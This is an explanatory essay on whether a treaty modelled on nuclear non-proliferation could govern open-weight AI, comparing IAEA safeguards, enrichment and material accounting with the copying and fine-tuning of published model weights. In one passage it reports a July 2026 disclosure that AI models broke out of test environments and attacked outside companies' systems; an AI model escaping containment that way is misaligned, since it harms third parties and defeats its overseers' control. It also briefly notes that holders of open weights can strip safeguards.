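# Could a Treaty Modelled on Nuclear Non-Proliferation Govern Open-Source AI?

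## The nuclear treaty, open-source AI and the argument that joins them

A non-proliferation treaty for open-source AI is a proposed international agreement in which states would limit who may build, hold or publish the most capable AI models. No such treaty exists. Its model is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Nearly every state belongs to the NPT, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. A similar treaty for AI appeals to people who fear that powerful AI will spread as easily as other software. The obvious difficulty is that a nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few can make and inspectors can count, whereas anyone with an internet connection can copy a software library or a model file.

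### What the NPT requires

The NPT divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia has taken), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and could do so only by giving up their weapons.

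Under Articles I and II, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and the rest promise not to make or acquire them. Articles IV and VI balance these promises. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for that purpose. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline, and many non-nuclear states criticise the five for slow progress.

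States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, before the NPT existed. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), a Chatham House commentary, explains that the agency's statute gives it two tasks. It must promote nuclear energy for peace, health and prosperity, and ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses that energy for military purposes. Article III of the NPT obliges each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept the agency's safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that check whether nuclear material stays in civilian use. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such obligation, though all of them have voluntarily opened some civilian sites. The agency cannot punish violations, but its board can report them to the UN Security Council, where each of the five holds a veto.

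Export controls add a barrier that the treaty itself only outlines. In 1974 India exploded a device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They keep common lists of nuclear material, equipment and technology, and they agree to sell the most sensitive items to non-nuclear-weapon states only if the buyer accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear activities. These guidelines are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export licences. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the whole regime as "essentially an export cartel on nuclear materials". This description leaves out the inspections, but it shows why supply matters, since a cartel works only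 while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

A member may also leave under Article X by giving the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and stating the extraordinary events that it believes have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

### The layers of open-source AI

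The models at issue are stored as files of numbers called weights. A developer trains a model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well. Open-source AI is all the public material used to make and run such models, and it has several layers.

Software libraries are the most widely used part of open-source AI. PyTorch, which researchers at Facebook released to the public in 2017, contains ready-made routines for building a neural network, working out how to adjust each weight, and spreading the work over many chips. A student with one laptop and a company with a hundred thousand chips can use the same library. Research papers are another part, such as the 2017 paper in which eight researchers at Google described the transformer, the design most language models still use. Open-source AI also includes data, such as the archive of web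 pages that the non-profit Common Crawl gives away. Weights cost the most to produce, because somebody must first prepare the data, do the engineering and pay for the computing.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes only the weights. Other people can download it, run it on their own hardware and change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training at a small fraction of the original cost. They cannot rebuild the model from scratch or examine its training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. By that definition, well-known models such as Meta's Llama family and those of the Chinese company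 DeepSeek are open-weight but not open-source. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets customers use the model only through a service.

This difference matters greatly for a treaty. A rule against publishing weights above some level of capability would bind a fairly small number of developers, while a rule against open-source AI in general would reach students, hospitals and car makers who use the same libraries for ordinary work. The nuclear regime also separates knowledge from material. Physics textbooks circulate freely, while the controls apply mainly to uranium, plutonium and the equipment for making them. Published weights don't fit neatly into either category. They spread like a textbook, but like enriched uranium they are the finished product of a long and expensive process, so whoever receives them can skip most of it.

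### Who has compared AI with nuclear weapons, and for what purpose

Bill Gates likened AI to nuclear technology in 2019, but the comparison became a matter of policy in 2023. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recounts, leading researchers signed a letter that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an equivalent of the IAEA. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear plants in the United States. Altman and two OpenAI colleagues also called for an international body like the IAEA to inspect the most advanced projects. In the same post, they asked governments not to apply such rules to companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold. By mid-2025 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, had also argued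 for an international institution, with the IAEA as a guide. AI Frontiers reports that he did so when an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that a time may come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems look less like airplanes and "more like weaponizable nuclear materials". Later writers quote that last phrase most, but the essay is more guarded than the quotations. For now, Amodei prefers to compare AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, and he wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory tests and the power to block a release. The last part of the essay is closer to the nuclear regime than the quoted phrase is. He asks democracies to share chips and chip-making machines within a coalition and deny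 them to adversaries, while trying to draw more countries in, which is close to a suppliers' group with benefits for members.

In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, uses Amodei's phrase to argue for a much harder policy. He wrote in the week of July 2026 when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and attacked the systems of outside companies. Daalder argues that governments do not let private firms own nuclear weapons, so they should also control and own AI if its builders sincerely rank it alongside those weapons. He even suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic. Public ownership of closed models would do nothing about weights that are already public. Daalder concedes that the barriers around advanced AI "are falling by the month", while those around the bomb are enormous and visible.

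Critics have pointed to that contrast from the start. Afina and Lewis argued in 2023 that inspectors can detect secret nuclear weapons work because it needs special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas software is intangible and open-source AI makes containment harder still. They preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration for product releases, and an international scientific panel like the one on climate change. They also argued that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. That claim has held up less well than their technical argument. The incidents of July 2026 make it difficult to call every serious concern hypothetical, although they involved closed models and did not endanger humanity.

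AI Frontiers published a fuller version of the objection in June 2025, based on three differences between AI and nuclear technology. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every industry, while nuclear fission has two main uses. Second, no cartel could keep others from any of AI's inputs as completely as from plutonium. Third, AI's strategic value rises by degrees, whereas even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position immediately. Superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, might bring a similar jump, the commentary concedes. Each difference makes a treaty harder, because states would lose more by giving up a technology with so many uses, suppliers would have little to withhold, and a gradual rise in value offers no natural place to draw a legal line.

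In September 2026 the nuclear policy analysts Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche examined the success of the nuclear order itself in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. According to Minval Politika's Russian rendering of the essay, President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, but there are still only nine. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under heavy American pressure, combined with offers of protection and market access. Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up largely because of cost, and Israeli air strikes destroyed those of Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and got it. If this reading is right, an AI treaty that copied the NPT's text would copy only part of what restrained states. One can reply that the NPT gave the states applying pressure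 a legal standard to cite, but these cases alone do not settle how much that standard added.

In the October 2026 podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) do not reject the nuclear experience outright. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and should come first. A War on the Rocks article from the end of September quotes two experts as saying that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general and improvable capability, which is the most important point for open-weight models.

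### What researchers borrow from the nuclear regime

The academic literature covers more than this public quarrel. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them by the problem they address.

Some of these works study the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies defeated, and the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Others borrow from nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from a bid for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the necessary infrastructure. A third group deals with domestic safety and borrows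 from nuclear licensing, liability law and incident reporting.

Work on international institutions for AI most often takes the IAEA as its model, though most analyses also stress the model's limits. Diffuse software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private firms play a larger part, and states do not agree on the danger as they did after Hiroshima. Several authors therefore apply the nuclear logic of controlling an input to advanced chips, the specialised processors on which developers train large models. O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" combines domestic regulation, shared benefits and restrictions on supply to states outside the agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+" that would pair limited proliferation of advanced AI with norms of use and benefit-sharing. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who set out the case for governing chips in detail, warn that the release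 of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

Hatz concludes that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warns against past mistakes and makes ambitious proposals thinkable. This is a fair defence of the research but weaker support for a treaty. Nuclear governance's failures can hold lessons for AI even if the technologies differ, but a mechanism that worked for nuclear technology can work for AI only if the features it depended on are also present. The 43 works also can't be treated as a count of expert opinion. Hatz searched for English-language texts and excluded those that made no recommendation for AI, so the sample leans towards authors who found the analogy useful.

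### An agency, a treaty and arms control

Three proposals are called nuclear-style governance. Altman's is for an agency that carries out inspections. Such an agency needs rules to inspect against, but those rules may be modest. For more than a decade before the NPT came into force, the IAEA could apply safeguards only where a state had agreed to them, often as a condition of buying a reactor. A similar agency for AI could test models and publish standards without forbidding anyone to have a model.

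A non-proliferation treaty limits the number of states that hold a technology by forbidding the rest to acquire it, and offers them something in return. Minval Politika reports that Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed such a treaty under which only states with sufficiently developed domestic regulation could have powerful AI chips. An important difference from the NPT is that a state could qualify at any time, whereas the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967.

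Arms control is an agreement between rivals who already have the weapon. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a class of their own missiles. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) complain that writers on AI move freely between this model and the IAEA's, although the two involve checking different things. IAEA inspectors check whether civilian nuclear material inside a state has gone missing. Under an arms control treaty, each party judges whether the other is complying, sometimes through very intrusive inspections and sometimes only from a distance.

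An arms control agreement between the United States and China could limit their largest training runs, and an agency could inspect frontier companies, while every published model remained available. Only the non-proliferation approach treats the spread of a capability to more states and private groups as the central problem, so open-source AI is a test of that approach in particular.

### The argument as five conditions

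The case for such a treaty starts from the premise that some models, now or soon, could help their users do harm on a scale that no government should tolerate, and that each new holder adds to the risk. Even if this is true, a treaty could contain the danger only if five conditions all hold at once. The NPT has never met any of them perfectly, so a fair test is whether AI could meet them about as well as nuclear technology has.

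1. There is a bottleneck, an input that is necessary, scarce and controllable, as enriched uranium or plutonium is for a bomb. This is false if a group can reach the dangerous capabilities with public weights and hardware that it can buy without anyone's permission.

2. Negotiators can define a limit, a threshold of computing or measured capability at which duties begin, and the limit keeps its meaning for years. It would lose that meaning if better methods or cheap fine-tuning brought the same capabilities to models that fall below it.

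3. Inspectors can verify compliance early enough for other states to react, and with no more access than states will grant. The condition fails if a government or company could train or keep a forbidden model at an undeclared facility, a site that inspectors do not know about, with little risk of discovery.

4. Members can enforce the rules against states, companies and individuals. They cannot if one outsider, by publishing the weights of a capable model, is able to undo the restraint of everyone else before any penalty takes effect.

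5. The bargain is acceptable, so that the states that matter gain more by joining and staying than by remaining free. This is false if the United States or China expects more from the race than from restraint, or if other countries see in the treaty only a means of keeping them behind.

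## How control of enriched material supports the nuclear treaty

A treaty first requires a bottleneck, which is an input that nobody can make the product without, that few can make, and that inspectors can count. Every type of nuclear explosive needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*). Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, call producing this material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

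Few countries produce enriched uranium on an industrial scale. The US Geological Survey counts only five plants in the world that convert uranium into the form used for enrichment. Three suppliers, Rosatom of Russia, the British-German-Dutch company Urenco and Orano of France, have most of the enrichment capacity that serves foreign customers. It is harder to determine how many countries could enrich uranium if they tried, and experts disagree about how much that number matters.

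The material can also be counted, though more accurately in some countries than in others. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), a yearly estimate by an independent panel of experts, puts the world total at the beginning of 2025 at about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. Non-nuclear-weapon states owned only about 4 tonnes of the uranium and 47 tonnes of the plutonium, all of it under safeguards. Most of the rest belongs to nuclear-armed states, and outsiders often have to estimate how much those states hold. This uncertainty does little harm to the NPT, because its safeguards are meant to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that also limited the leading powers would need a better count of what those powers hold.

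### What enrichment does

Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. Only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need about 5%, while weapon designers prefer more than 90%. Uranium at 20% or above counts as highly enriched.

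The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer by the physicist John Holdren, describes the usual method. Operators feed a uranium gas into centrifuges whose rotors turn at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. The richer gas goes on to the next centrifuge, and the poorer gas returns to the previous one. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of them.

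Engineers measure the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units, which depend on the starting and final concentrations, not on the type of machine. A large power reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of 5% fuel a year. Holdren calculates that enriching this fuel takes 146,000 units, which is a year's continuous work for about 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges. The same machines could enrich enough uranium for roughly 15 to 30 bombs of the simplest type each year. A plant just big enough to supply one power station is therefore more than big enough for a weapons programme, so its size alone does not show what it is for.

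Enriching uranium for reactor fuel, which the NPT allows, is also most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade. Making one kilogram at 93% requires about 232 kilograms of natural uranium. Enriching this to 5%, the level used in reactor fuel, takes 143.6 units of work and leaves 19.7 kilograms to process further. Going from 5% to 93% takes another 58 units. By Holdren's figures, then, enrichment to 5% accounts for 71% of the work, and NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019) gives 70%. The share rises to about 90% for uranium enriched to 20%, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), and to 97% at 60%, the highest level that Iran is known to have produced.

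Plutonium forms in a reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. It stays in the spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide.

### How inspectors keep account of the material

Under the NPT, a non-nuclear-weapon state declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and gives the agency the design of each facility. For a new plant, it submits the design before any material arrives. The operator divides the site into zones called material balance areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports, then check them against the material itself by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. Seals and cameras help show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

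A state that wanted to cheat might falsify its records, replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another site while inspectors were present. The checks are meant to make each tactic risky. In the IAEA's 2001 glossary, a broken seal or a refusal to let inspectors in counts as a possible anomaly, even if nobody has shown that material is missing.

The agency plans inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which it cannot exclude the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Speed matters as well. Unless the agency has already concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities, its goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity within:

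- one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor;
- three months for such material in irradiated fuel;
- one year for natural or low-enriched uranium, which would need further processing.

These times roughly match how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon components, although the agency estimates that plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form would take only seven to ten days.

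The basic calculation is simple. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines material unaccounted for (MUF) as the difference between what the books show and what the operator measures:

MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant processing plutonium powder starts the period with 100 kilograms, receives 400 and ships 380. Its books should then show 120 kilograms. If the operator measures 118, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 2 kilograms. This doesn't prove theft, because scales and samples are never exact and some powder sticks inside the equipment. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 1.5 kilograms and inspectors accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, they would treat only losses above about 2.5 kilograms as suspicious, so this result would pass. If the operator instead measured 110 kilograms, the missing 10 kilograms would exceed both the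 alarm level and the significant quantity.

The same arithmetic works badly at a very large plant. With ten times as much material and errors that grow in proportion, the alarm level would be about 25 kilograms, three times the significant quantity. Someone could remove enough plutonium for a bomb, a little at a time, and the loss might still look like measurement error. Inspectors have to make up for this with seals, cameras and more frequent checks. Counting is more reliable where the material comes in separate items, such as fuel assemblies at a power reactor, because the MUF there should be exactly zero.

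The significant quantity is a compromise. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) disputes the common belief that it is the minimum needed for a bomb, and reports that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. If the agency adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect plutonium about twice as often, at its member states' expense. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face a similar choice between a cautious threshold and one that inspectors can afford to check.

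### Iraq's hidden programme and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections. A former inspector said in an interview for PNNL, an American national laboratory, that his colleagues had visited the Tuwaitha nuclear site under heavy escort and seen only two or three of its facilities. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. They uncovered an enrichment programme that was on course to produce large amounts of highly enriched uranium by the mid-1990s, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*.

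To protect the secret, Iraq removed equipment from the sites and hid it, according to an IAEA account reproduced by FAS. It continued to conceal parts of its centrifuge work for years. The agency eventually concluded that Iraq had not succeeded in making a weapon. In the same findings, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the agency reported that Iraq had extracted uranium from its own ore and made industrial quantities of feed material for one of its enrichment methods.

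Inspectors could not have detected this from the material balance, because the declared accounts can balance even when a state leaves other material out of them. Iraq's legal obligations covered all its nuclear material, declared or not, but inspectors had few means of looking for undeclared material.

The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform programme called 93+2. The agency could adopt some measures at once, such as taking environmental samples where inspectors already had access. Others needed new legal authority, which states could grant by accepting the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol requires a state to report more of its nuclear activities and gives inspectors access to more places, so the agency can look for undeclared work as well as check declared material.

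States can refuse the protocol, and even where it applies, inspectors can take years to reach a conclusion about undeclared activities. At the end of 2024 it was in force in 137 of the states with comprehensive safeguards. According to the agency's statement for that year, reproduced in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), inspectors could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For another 61, they could conclude this only about declared material, because their evaluation of possible undeclared activities was unfinished. Nuclear verification is therefore much better at tracking known material than at proving that no other material exists.

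### Why the Khan network did not spread the bomb everywhere

Nuclear knowledge has leaked too, most seriously through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the 1970s for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco. He took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan and led the enrichment programme that helped the country build a bomb. Later he ran a network that sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The network collapsed after Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003 and handed over its equipment.

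The centrifuge designs Khan sold saved his customers years of research, but the buyers still had to obtain precisely made parts, assemble and run a large number of machines, and feed them with uranium gas. Libya had the designs and many of the parts, yet it never built a working enrichment plant. Each step also took time and gave foreign intelligence services something to find. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that large movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders are relatively easy to notice.

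The leak still did harm. Pakistan and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and Khan's designs gave Iran's enrichment programme its start. Material controls turned what might have been a quick transfer into a long project that other governments could interrupt, but some buyers were determined enough to finish it. Someone who copies the weights of an AI model does not have to complete a long project that governments could interrupt.

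### Whether material control kept the number at nine

Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a former adviser to the US State Department, disputes that control of technology explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. He also warns that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said his team had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and concluded that the technical barrier disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s. More than a dozen countries had developed the technology independently, and many of them, including Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon.

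*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes a passage from Kemp's article that shows how much easier enrichment became. Early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year could run on a single diesel generator. American officials had expected this. In a declassified report from around 1960, published by the National Security Archive (2012), the Union Carbide Nuclear Company judged that a small secret centrifuge plant would not be too difficult to build.

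If so many states could have built the bomb, something else must have restrained them. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear weapons programme at Longview Philanthropy, argues in Asterisk that most governments weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. Like Panda and LaRoche, he thinks American protection and outside pressure mattered, and he adds that the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its bloc. He thinks a growing norm against acquiring the weapons may have mattered even more. He likens the NPT in its early years to "a white picket fence" that served more as a signal than as a barrier.

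Some of the history fits this explanation well. In 1963 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more states might acquire the bomb within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Four of them eventually did, although South Africa later dismantled its weapons. Of the four that did not, Australia, Japan and West Germany were American allies. But Sweden was neutral, and Britain and France built their own bombs despite being American allies.

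Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium by IPFM's count, or about 5,500 significant quantities. Much of it is stored in Britain and France, but Japan plainly has the means to obtain weapons material, so something other than scarcity must explain why it has not built weapons. Because the stock is under safeguards, Japan's neighbours do not have to take its restraint entirely on trust.

This suggests that the two explanations are compatible. Alliances, pressure and norms gave most states good reasons not to build the bomb. Material controls made building one slow, expensive and more likely to be detected, which gave other governments time to apply pressure. The controls would have achieved much less without powerful states willing to act on what inspectors found, and those states would have had less evidence to act on if a bomb had needed no special material.

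Kemp's evidence also concerns governments, which have alliances to lose and economies that sanctions can damage. A terrorist group has neither, so it has little political reason for restraint. No private group is known to have produced fissile material, and the difficulty of making or stealing it remains the main obstacle for such groups. A treaty on open-source AI would have to restrain private groups as well as states, so it would depend more on a physical bottleneck than the NPT does.

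## What open-source software and published weights put beyond control

AI would have a bottleneck like enriched uranium only if at least one of its inputs were necessary, scarce and controllable. Developers depend on software libraries, published methods, data, skilled people and, if they start from an existing model, its weights. Unpublished weights come closest to meeting all three conditions. Advanced chips, the main physical input, are a separate case.

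### What a software library supplies

A neural network learns by making small corrections to its weights. Imagine a network that makes its prediction by multiplying a single weight by the input. If the weight is 3 and the input is 2, the prediction is 6. If the right answer is 10, the squared error is 16. To correct the weight, the program needs the derivative, which measures how the error changes when the weight changes. Here it is 2 × 2 × (6 − 10) = −16. The minus sign means that a higher weight would reduce the error, so the program raises the weight slightly, to 3.16 if the step size is 0.01. The next prediction is 6.32, a little closer to 10.

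A large model has billions of weights in many layers, and the correction to each weight during training depends on the layers after it. Before general-purpose libraries existed, a developer worked out the derivatives for these corrections on paper, wrote code for them, and looked for mistakes that could spoil the training without stopping the program. To use graphics chips, the developer also had to write low-level code that divided the arithmetic among thousands of small processors and moved numbers in and out of memory. Changing the design could mean redoing much of this work.

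With PyTorch, the developer describes the layers in a few lines of code. One command then computes every derivative, and another adjusts all the weights. Other routines load the data, save the results and handle the low-level work on graphics chips.

Anyone can download PyTorch for free, and its licence allows copying and modification. Its maintainers could stop issuing new versions, and a government could block the main download sites, but existing copies would keep working. Old versions would eventually lack support for new chips, although other programmers could add it. So although such libraries are close to necessary, they are neither scarce nor controllable.

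Open-source software libraries don't supply the compute needed for a large training run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. OpenAI reported that the training took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which is about 240 years on a single chip. A thousand chips could finish in about three months, given enough power, fast connections and engineers to keep the run going when parts fail.

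### Methods, data and people

Published methods are free to read, and nobody can withdraw them once other researchers have learned them. They can also save a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its December 2025 model, V3.2, with a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Yet V3.2 scores 146 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Some of that gain probably came from better data rather than published methods.

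Leading companies now keep some of their methods secret, so the newest ones are harder to obtain, but employees take what they know with them when they change jobs. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, previously worked for OpenAI, as Ding and Anderson note in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Governments can restrict recruitment and travel, but they cannot take back what somebody has learned, as Khan's career showed in the nuclear case. Large training runs require skilled people, who are scarce and expensive, and this probably slows newcomers more than any lack of papers or libraries. Adapting an existing model requires far fewer skilled people.

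Raw data is easy to get from sources such as Common Crawl, but a developer still has to remove duplicates and rubbish, and add harder material such as worked solutions to problems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter (roughly, per weight in use at any moment) has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022.

Most companies keep their finished training data private. In a September 2026 study, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases, and Tom's Hardware reports in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that none came with the data recipe the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Some research projects publish theirs, such as OLMo from the institute AI2. Good training data is therefore scarce, but a treaty could hardly treat it like uranium, because people can copy it and many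 different collections would serve the same purpose.

### Why publishing weights matters more than publishing code

Until a company publishes a model's weights, it alone can decide who uses the model and on what terms. If it has published only the training code, a rival can match the model only by finding the chips, data and engineers and paying for a large training run.

A recipient of gpt-oss-120b's weights avoids the computing cost of training the model. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours of training cost $4.2 million, excluding salaries, data and earlier experiments. Fine-tuning with economical methods takes hours on a single high-end chip, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. Ten hours would cost $20 at the same price. Even an ambitious project that used a thousand chip-hours would cost $2,000, about 0.05% of the original computing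 cost.

Producing reactor-grade uranium also takes most of the enrichment work needed for a weapon, but whoever diverts it still needs a centrifuge plant to do the rest. Reactors use up their fuel, and an exporter that ships a tonne has a tonne less. Copying weights, by contrast, leaves the original file in place. If inspectors applied the IAEA's formula to a company's stock of weights, the material unaccounted for would be zero however many copies had left the company.

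Published weights are also easy to copy. Kimi K3, a very large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. It would fit on one ordinary hard drive and take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection.

Running such a model is harder. Mozilla suggests using 64 or more specialised chips for Kimi K3, and its report describes the model as open but not runnable by most people who hold it. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. This limits what a small group can do with its own equipment, but the group could rent a larger system, and small models are improving. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models from a year or less earlier.

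The uranium comparison also overstates what fine-tuning can do. Further enrichment reliably turns reactor fuel into weapons material, but fine-tuning a weak model does not reliably produce a dangerous one. Fine-tuning can still add useful skills. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own coding model on the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The risk from a published model therefore depends mainly on its abilities at release, and partly on what users can cheaply add later.

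Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, refuse customers or withdraw the model. When Anthropic retired two of its Claude models, every application that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop working. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these powers, and anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards.

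In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers. Within about two weeks, somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the file continued to circulate. Later versions came with a licence that prohibited military use. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military researchers used a Llama model anyway, and concludes that such licence terms are often hard to enforce.

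### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Since nobody can reverse a release, much depends on how soon open-weight models reach the abilities that worry governments. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged 8 points on its index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2. The uncertainty ranges of those two scores overlap, so the average is more reliable than any single comparison.

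Other general measures give similar results. Mozilla, which advocates for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete. The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

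These figures do not show the gap closing steadily. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI's average was about three months in October 2025, slightly shorter than its later figure.

Cyber-attack skills matter more to a treaty than general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed models on these skills, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

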